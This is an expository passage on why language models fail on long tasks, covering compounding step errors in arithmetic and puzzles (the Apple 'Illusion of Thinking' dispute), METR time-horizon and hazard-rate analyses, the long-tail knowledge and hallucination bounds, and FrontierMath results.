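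On five-digit multiplication, GPT-4 almost never got the whole product right, but it got the first and last digits right practically every time. It got the last two digits right in only 63% of cases. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits. A model that has learned these shortcuts can produce a plausible number without doing the full calculation.

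Dziri and colleagues also classified the errors in the models' working. Errors carried forward from earlier steps usually outnumbered new miscalculations, so the models could mostly do single steps. Some values were right even though the working for them was wrong. When GPT-3 correctly answered a four-digit by two-digit multiplication problem, a size it had not been trained on, its working contained at least one error in 82.3% of cases. Dziri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had memorised answers. It shows at least that the model did not get those answers by following its working.

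### The claim that errors must accumulate

The paper also contains two mathematical results. The first applies the pⁿ law to width, the number n of separate calculations that a task combines. If errors are independent and wrong parts rarely combine into a right answer by chance, the final answer is almost always wrong for large n.

The second concerns depth, where a model applies the same operation again and again to its own result. Let ε be the chance that a step goes wrong, sₙ the chance that the result is right after n steps, and c the largest chance that a step turns a wrong value back into the right one. Then

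sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, the upper limit on sₙ approaches c/(c + ε), the same expression as in the on-track and off-track model of recovery that answers LeCun's argument. If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, the limit is only 1%, compared with 91% in the example given for that model.

The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on c being much smaller than ε. Dziri and colleagues defend this assumption by treating recovery as a calculation on a wrong input that happens to give the right output. That was a fair description of models that wrote each step once and moved on, but reasoning models also go back, check a line and replace it.

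### Apple's four puzzles

Apple's researchers asked whether reasoning models had overcome these limits. They used four puzzles:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of N disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with one empty space between the colours, and the two groups have to change places without moving backwards. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
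- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack.

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a long chain of thought. The tests of final accuracy also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

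On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models while using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both types scored zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to decline at seven or eight disks. In its chains of thought, Claude often found the solution to easy puzzles early and then went on to consider wrong ones. It found the solution to medium puzzles late and never found the solution to hard ones.

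Two other findings drew the most attention. The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got bigger, but shortened near the size where accuracy reached zero, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. This effect was strongest in o3-mini. Apple's researchers also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same size.

They concluded that the models have trouble even carrying out steps they are given. This seems right for the Tower of Hanoi and agrees with the running-sum experiment, where models failed although they were given the plan. The evidence from Checker Jumping is weaker, because the algorithm in that prompt has the model try each possible move in turn and go back when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for the same two puzzles. Its prompts give the optimal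 strategy and ask for the position after every move, which lets researchers distinguish choosing a wrong move from recording a move's result incorrectly.

### The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. If accuracy per move is constant, each extra disk roughly squares the success rate.

| Disks | Moves | 99% step accuracy | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
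| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that makes 99.9% of its moves correctly solves the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi about 36% of the time and the twelve-disk version less than 2% of the time. On a graph of accuracy against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is just as reliable on each move as it was with five disks.

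The published figures for DeepSeek-R1 fit this account. It solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which implies a step accuracy of about 99.3%. At that rate, it should solve the nine-disk puzzle about 3% of the time, so there is more than a 40% chance that 25 attempts would all fail. Apple reports that R1's accuracy collapsed at nine disks.

In a later version of the paper, Apple's researchers reply to the suggestion that random sampling over many moves causes the collapse. They ran R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token, and it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random token choice as the main cause. A small share of wrong moves could still compound, because the most probable token can also be wrong. There is also only one eight-disk puzzle, and a model at temperature zero should answer it the same way each time, so a score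 of zero amounts to little more than one failed attempt.

The same problem affects their result for Blocks World, where R1 scored 44.1% on four blocks with sampling and collapsed at that size without it. (No number of successes out of 25 or fewer attempts gives 44.1%, so the number of attempts must have varied.)

Errors compounding over more moves can't explain the differences between puzzles. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed about 100 moves but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs 11. In River Crossing, they typically broke a rule at about the fourth move.

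### A joke that became the best-known reply

Within days of the paper's release, a comment titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* was circulating widely. Alex Lawsen had written most of it with Anthropic's Claude Opus and meant it as satire. Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen as saying that a researcher explained to him that reviewers regularly receive serious submissions of about the same quality, so readers could not tell it was a joke. The Decoder also reports that Lawsen never intended it as a genuine rebuttal. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, defended Apple by pointing to the comment's mathematical mistakes (*Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*).

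The revised version of Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, admits several of these mistakes. At least one of its objections is still right, and the paper's origin doesn't settle whether the others are.

### Output limits

Lawsen's first objection is that models ran out of tokens, or stopped because they were about to. The original comment assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves after every move. The token count then grows with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens are enough for only six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models usually write the list once. At about ten tokens per move, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit.

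The revised comment argues instead that models cut their answers short on purpose. It cites a user who found models writing that the pattern continues and that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

Apple replies that the first wrong move comes too early to be blamed on a shortage of space. It usually comes within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten disks, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight. Apple also dropped puzzles with more than twelve disks. If these early errors are illegal moves, as Apple's description implies, a shortage of space can't have caused them.

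*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection with an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, continuing from the current position. The model had ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks upward.

This is good evidence against output limits as the cause of the failures. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also take it as evidence of a weakness in reasoning, but it supports that conclusion less well. If the error rate is constant, splitting a problem doesn't improve accuracy, so the model would fail at the same size anyway.

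Their other experiment points more clearly to a problem with planning. Two copies of Gemini took turns proposing moves and began to struggle at only four disks. In most attempts they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without getting closer to the goal.

### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's second objection is correct. Apple used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, and puzzles with six or more pairs have no solution with that boat. The models scored zero on these unsolvable puzzles.

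Apple's later version leaves out these sizes. It describes the change as a refinement, on the grounds that the puzzle behaves differently with six or more pairs, and argues that the main finding stands because the models already failed with three.

Not every model of the time failed this way. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions, again with ten attempts each. It had little trouble with two-seat boats, including the three-pair puzzle, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It struggled with three-seat boats when there were four pairs and especially when there were five.

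The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests because the boat has four seats. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. The solution repeats this pattern for 197 crossings. The result shows that a reasoning model can write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when it doesn't have to search for them. With five pairs and three seats, few sequences work and the solver has to find one.

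### Length mistaken for difficulty

The same contrast supports Lawsen's third objection, that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. The Tower of Hanoi needs many moves, but each is easy to find. In the shortest solution, every other move shifts the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal move of another disk. Blocks World has shorter solutions but far more choices at each step.

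Lawsen adds that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the checking program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly for all large cases. A model that followed the instruction was therefore attempting a harder task than the one Apple scored. The prompt in Apple's later version no longer asks for the shortest solution.

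Apple's researchers largely accept the general point. They now write that they use the number of moves only to compare different sizes of the same puzzle. They attribute the weak results on River Crossing to the models having seen few large examples, which are rare on the web. This explanation is close to Dziri and colleagues' pattern-matching account, but Apple couldn't check its explanation because it didn't have access to the training data.

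### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with what Lawsen calls very high accuracy, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there were too few trials for firm statistics.

Apple's researchers respond that programs for these puzzles are common in training data, so writing one reveals little about a model's ability to work through a problem. They compare the request to that of a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair if the goal is to measure what the network can do alone. AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why that should be the goal, since even ordinary chatbots can now run code and search the internet.

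The program test shows that the models had the method for the Tower of Hanoi, whether they recalled it or worked it out. In Apple's own trial, supplying the algorithm made no difference. Together, these results show that the models failed on that puzzle in executing the method. The two sides disagree mainly about whether reliable execution counts as part of reasoning.

### What the dispute left open

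It is less clear whether models are less accurate on each move when the puzzle is larger. The Tower of Hanoi is an unusually clean test of this, because the first 255 moves of the shortest ten-disk solution are the eight-disk solution, and the first 1,023 moves for twelve disks are the ten-disk solution. If accuracy fell only because errors compound over more moves, models would be equally likely to get through the first 100 moves in all three puzzles.

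Apple reports that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. Chance could easily produce this difference between two single attempts, because at an error rate of 1% per move, 39% of attempts fail within 50 moves and 37% get through 100 without an error. If the same difference holds for averages over 25 attempts, chance is unlikely to explain it, and the size of the puzzle must be affecting moves that are otherwise identical.

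The shorter chains of thought could explain the errors, since a model that works through fewer moves before answering has fewer chances to catch a mistake. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also saw Gemini use fewer tokens per request on the puzzles it could not solve. Nobody in the dispute tested whether forcing the models to reason for longer on large puzzles made errors rarer. These experiments also did not separate the effect of too little checking from that of the attention noise proposed by Raju and Netrapalli, which likewise grows with length.

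The puzzle size at which models fail has probably increased since. GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps on the running sum. At the same error rate on the Tower of Hanoi, it would solve 12 disks about two thirds of the time and 13 disks somewhat less than half the time. Output limits would also matter at that size, because a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000 tokens. Other researchers used a system that splits the work into single moves and votes on each one, and it completed a solution of more than a million moves.

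*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests newer models, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. It attributes the difficulty of the Tower of Hanoi to small errors compounding as each added disk doubles the length of the solution. If a newer model could solve larger puzzles before its accuracy collapsed, it could be because it made fewer of these errors or because it no longer shortened its reasoning on large puzzles. Only the error rate on the shared opening moves would distinguish these explanations.

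## What success rates on long tasks say about failure within a task

Researchers can see which move went wrong in the Tower of Hanoi, but when an AI agent spends hours on a software project, they usually know only whether the finished work passed its tests. Several researchers have tried to infer how agents fail during such tasks by comparing success rates on short and long ones. They have reached conflicting conclusions from the same data, which come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

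### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it. Its 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, took people between one second and 30 hours. Recognising which of four files is a shell script takes about 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. For most tasks, the researchers averaged the times of professionals' successful attempts. They estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

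Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, measured by how long it takes a person rather than the agent, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 1/2, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

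The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

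A single model's horizon is very uncertain, because tasks that take people equally long can differ widely in difficulty for models. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and the results generally stayed within the earlier margins of error, which are wide. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimates GPT-5's horizon at 121 minutes on the old tasks and 241 on the new ones. The horizon also depends on which people are timed, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software.

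As models began to solve most of the tasks, the estimates also became more sensitive to the method of analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, but the human times for the longer ones are estimates. Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

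### Ord's half-life

The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate per minute of human time. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the pⁿ law with minutes in place of steps. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

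The formula also predicts the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives

t/h = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, an agent that gets through each of three equal stretches with probability 0.8 gets through all three with probability 0.8³, or about 51%.

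The ratios from METR's data are lower. In the table, the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the ones Ord used. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR results quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts. The other 80% horizons are calculated from the slopes of the curves Zhao fitted to METR's newer tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
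| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 min | 55 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 min | 68 min | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 min | 129 min | 0.13 |

Ord had only the first row and considered 0.25 close enough to 0.322, given the noise in the data, but noise is a less convincing explanation when every ratio is too low.

People fit the half-life model even less well. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard rate predicts a success rate of 0.4% on 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is the correct value for 6 hours.) Their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

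The transcripts suggest another reason to doubt that most failures come from mistakes the model couldn't fix. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by o1 and found that the model abandoned the task too early in 16. It kept repeating a failed action in only 2, compared with 12 of 31 failed runs by an older GPT-4 model.

### Curves with a falling hazard rate

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival researchers use when the hazard rate changes over time:

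P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale and κ sets how the hazard rate changes over time. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The rate falls if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1.

Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model and for people. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took this to mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it survives the early part of a task, and that the effect is stronger in people. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but κ had no clear relation to model size.

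This analysis changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The change matters most for tasks that require high reliability. The next table applies both formulas to an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours.

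| Required success rate | Constant hazard rate | Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 hours | 37 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

With κ = 0.6, the Weibull curve's 80% horizon is 0.15 of its 50% horizon, which is within the range of measured ratios. But METR's curve fits the data about as well. Hamilton found that each curve fit better for seven models, and that METR's fit slightly better in a combined analysis. The two curves nearly agree for success rates between 20% and 80%, but diverge outside that range. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve than on METR's, and that we can't tell from the data which is right. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at very low failure rates would require more than 10,000 tasks.

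### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard rate

The success rates at 10 minutes and at 100 minutes come from different sets of tasks, but Hamilton and Ord read the curve as if it followed one attempt through time. Zhao objects that such a curve can't show how the hazard rate changes within a task, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on hard tasks and 1,000 minutes on easy ones, and half the tasks of each length are hard. Its hazard rate is constant within each task. On 10-minute tasks, it succeeds 50% of the time on the hard ones and 99.3% on the easy ones, or 75% overall. On 100-minute tasks, its success rates are 0.1% and 93%, or 47% overall.

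If the hazard rate were constant and the same for every task, a 75% success rate at 10 minutes would imply 0.75¹⁰, or about 5%, at 100 minutes. The actual figure is 47%, so the hazard rate seems to fall sharply, from 3.5% per minute to less than 0.1% if the curve is read as the history of one attempt. The apparent fall comes from averaging easy and hard tasks, which may also explain why accuracy declined so slowly in Panda and colleagues' tests of long procedures. This mixture has an 80% horizon of about 7 minutes and a 50% horizon of about 49, a ratio of 0.15, the same as for the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

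Real tasks do differ in difficulty for reasons other than length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, reducing 46% to about 21%. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users, so a mix of easier and harder tasks could explain why the success rate fell only to 35%.

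Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Hamilton warned that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data. Zhao adds a precise statement of what the curve leaves open. Suppose the chance of success on a task is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

where Z is the difficulty of the task, k describes how the hazard rate changes within it, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Zhao proves that a METR curve with slope β is compatible with every value of k from β upwards. For GPT-5.2, β is about 0.67. The hazard rate within each task could therefore be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2) and still produce exactly the same curve. A rising hazard rate only requires a wider spread of difficulty to offset it. More tasks with one attempt each would make the curve more precise but would not reveal k.

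### What repeated runs add

Running the same task several times helps show whether an agent's success rate reflects differences between tasks or chance within each task. If an agent solves 47% of tasks because it always solves some and never solves others, two runs of the same task always have the same outcome. If it has a 47% chance of success on every task, two runs often differ.

In Zhao's model, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is p², which is exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k). This equals the chance of succeeding once on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. That factor is two if the hazard rate is constant (k = 1), more than two if it falls (k < 1), and less than two if it rises (k > 1).

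In the mixture above, two runs of the same 100-minute task both succeed 44% of the time, which is also the success rate of single runs on 200-minute tasks. If all tasks were equally difficult and the hazard rate fell within each one, the single-run curve would be the same, but both runs would succeed only 0.47², or 22%, of the time.

Zhao estimated k from the many repeated runs in METR's public data. In the main analyses, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard rate. In the older data, the results for all five leading models (o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) pointed to a rising one. For these models, succeeding twice on a task was as hard as succeeding once on a task 1.18 to 1.35 times as long, depending on the model. A constant hazard rate would give a factor of 2, and the 95% intervals were all below 1.75.

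The newer data give a less consistent result. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, the estimates for nine of ten leading models pointed to a rising hazard rate. With only pairs from separate batches, five models had enough data, and the estimates for three of them pointed the same way. Zhao also analysed tasks that METR had timed on people separately from tasks with estimated times. The estimates pointed to a rising rate for none of the ten models in the first group and none of the six with enough data in the second. Smaller samples may explain part of this. But the typical estimate also moved towards a constant hazard rate in both groups, so combining the two kinds of task may have created some of the original effect. Zhao has not identified the cause.

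### Assumptions behind the reanalysis

The conclusion about rising hazard rates depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't verify:

- Repeated runs are independent. If a server fault makes several runs fail together, they agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard rate. Zhao compared runs that started in separate batches to reduce this problem, but some faults could last across batches.
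- Long tasks have the same mix of difficulty, relative to their length, as short ones.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to run again, and which runs to exclude, did not depend on the results in a way that distorts the comparison.
- METR's formula describes the single-run curve correctly. Zhao tried an analysis without this assumption, but it was too imprecise to be informative.
- A 10-minute task is like the first 10 minutes of a longer one.

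The last assumption is doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Without the assumption, a value of k above 1 means only that the chance of failure grows faster than human time. The agent might become less reliable as it works, or long tasks might contain harder steps from the start.

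Zhao's paper is also a recent preprint by a single author, who reports having checked the proofs and results after AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting. The objection to inferring a falling hazard rate from the curve still holds, because the example with two half-lives proves it. The evidence for a rising rate is much weaker and needs independent replication, although it agrees with the rising error rates that other researchers measured directly in step-by-step tests.

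Zhao proposes cutting the same task off at several points, for example after 10, 30 and 100 minutes of human work, and running agents repeatedly on each version. Each longer version would contain the shorter ones, so differences in difficulty between tasks could no longer be mistaken for a change in the hazard rate. METR's existing tasks don't allow this comparison because each one appears at only one length. Researchers could also insert errors at chosen points to measure how often agents recover.

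## Accuracy on questions deep inside specialised fields

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty because some need facts or methods that few people have written about. A model is less likely to recall a fact that was rare in its training text, and a wrong fact can ruin a derivation just as an arithmetic error can.

### Facts that few documents mention

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of relevant training documents. For example, for the question "Where was Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is rough, because of 300 such documents they read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

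The largest version of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 of its training documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The rare questions weren't inherently harder. People who could read the background text scored higher on them than on the common ones, and so did small language models when the prompt contained the right paragraph from Wikipedia. The models did worse on rare questions without that text because they hadn't retained the facts, though they could use them when given.

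Kandpal and colleagues tested whether the documents caused the difference by training a model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few.

Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly, but accuracy rose slowly with size. If that trend held, a BLOOM model would have needed more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents in the training data. This estimate assumes that only size changes, but developers have since improved training methods and given models search tools.

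*Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4 was less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones. In the paper's academic category, GPT-4's accuracy was only 16% even on the most popular subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, concludes that models still fail on rare and specialised knowledge and that researchers still understand these failures poorly.

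### A lower limit on errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that some errors of this kind are unavoidable for a base model, one trained only to imitate a large body of text. The argument uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a collector catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern birthdays the model has never seen and can only guess.

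With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, each a question with a response. The singleton rate s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. m is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m, taken together, δ is the difference between how often the model produces them and how often they occur in the kind of text it learned from. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but this doesn't contradict the theorem because its δ would be large.

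With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a million training examples about birthdays, the bound is 7.7%. With 100 million examples it is 18%, and with 10,000 it is below zero and therefore uninformative. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate when the training set is large, so the bound can't be made much tighter.

The theorem has several conditions:

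- The facts are arbitrary, so knowing some answers gives no help with others.
- Each answer can be written in only one way, and the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either condition fails.
- The questions people ask have the same distribution as those in the training text.
- The model is well calibrated, so δ is small.

The first condition excludes much technical knowledge. A model that has never seen the lemma about groups with 1,235 elements could still derive it, but it can't derive a birthday or a part's catalogue number. The bound also doesn't cover some arbitrary facts, because people repeat them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which proved an earlier version of the bound, suggests that publication titles appear often enough that there is no statistical reason for models to invent them.

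Obscure facts make up a far larger share of specialists' questions than of text on the web. If a model's errors fall mostly on such facts, its error rate on specialists' questions will be higher than its average error rate.

Base models tend to be calibrated because this kind of miscalibration raises the loss that training minimises. Further training can change this, and Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, reduced hallucination by deliberately making models miscalibrated, concentrating probability on well-learned facts.

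### One rare fact per step

Suppose a model carries out each step of a derivation with 99.9% accuracy if it has the facts it needs, but every step also requires a different rare fact. Step accuracy is then 99.9% times the chance of recalling the fact. The horizon formula gives these results:

| Chance of recalling each fact | Step accuracy | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 693 steps |
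| 99% | 98.9% | 63 steps |
| 96% | 95.9% | 17 steps |
| 90% | 89.9% | 7 steps |

A model that recalls 90% of the facts it needs fails most derivations of seven steps or more when every step needs a new fact. If only every tenth step needs one, the horizon (the length at which the model succeeds half the time) is about 60 steps. If the whole derivation needs a single fact, the horizon is 588 steps.

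When a model doesn't know a fact but can derive it, the problem becomes longer. If deriving each fact took 20 additional steps, at 99.9% accuracy per step, the model would get through 33 of the original steps. That is far fewer than 693, but more than if it relied on recall and got 96% of the facts right.

Repeated attempts can also separate missing knowledge from random slips, since a model that lacks a fact will probably fail every time. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compares many runs of 2025 models on difficult mathematics problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. GPT-5 solved 46% of all the problems at least once, and ChatGPT Agent solved 49%. Search therefore seems to have helped with problems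 that more attempts could not solve, although the systems may also have differed in other ways.

### FrontierMath from launch to saturation

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. When the first three tiers came out in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of the problems.

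Tier 4 followed in July 2025 with 50 problems. Its writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, typically did a few weeks of research in their own field and turned the result into a question whose answer a program could check. The figures for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The others come from a Chinese news report, Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

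| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Revised | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Revised | 97.6% |

In September 2026 Astra solved the one Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The score of 97.6% represents 40 of Epoch AI's 41 private problems. An earlier prediction that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades was out of date within 14 months.

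Part of the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol may come from the benchmark's revision. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had wrong answer keys and were among the 48 private problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 60% on the original set. Sina reports that Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. That method could miss errors that the models share with the answer key. Wrong keys are a particular danger in specialised fields because few people can check the answers.

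Another concern is that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions. The model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. Access is unlikely to explain Astra's result. If Epoch AI kept the same problems hidden after the revision, at least 13 of the 20 hidden problems remain, and Astra missed at most one of them.

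Scores by tier don't show how much the need for rare knowledge lowers accuracy. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4, but Tier 4 has so few problems that the difference could be due to chance. Problems in higher tiers also take longer to solve, with a typical problem taking a specialist several hours and the hardest taking days. Any real difference could therefore come from the number of steps rather than the knowledge required.

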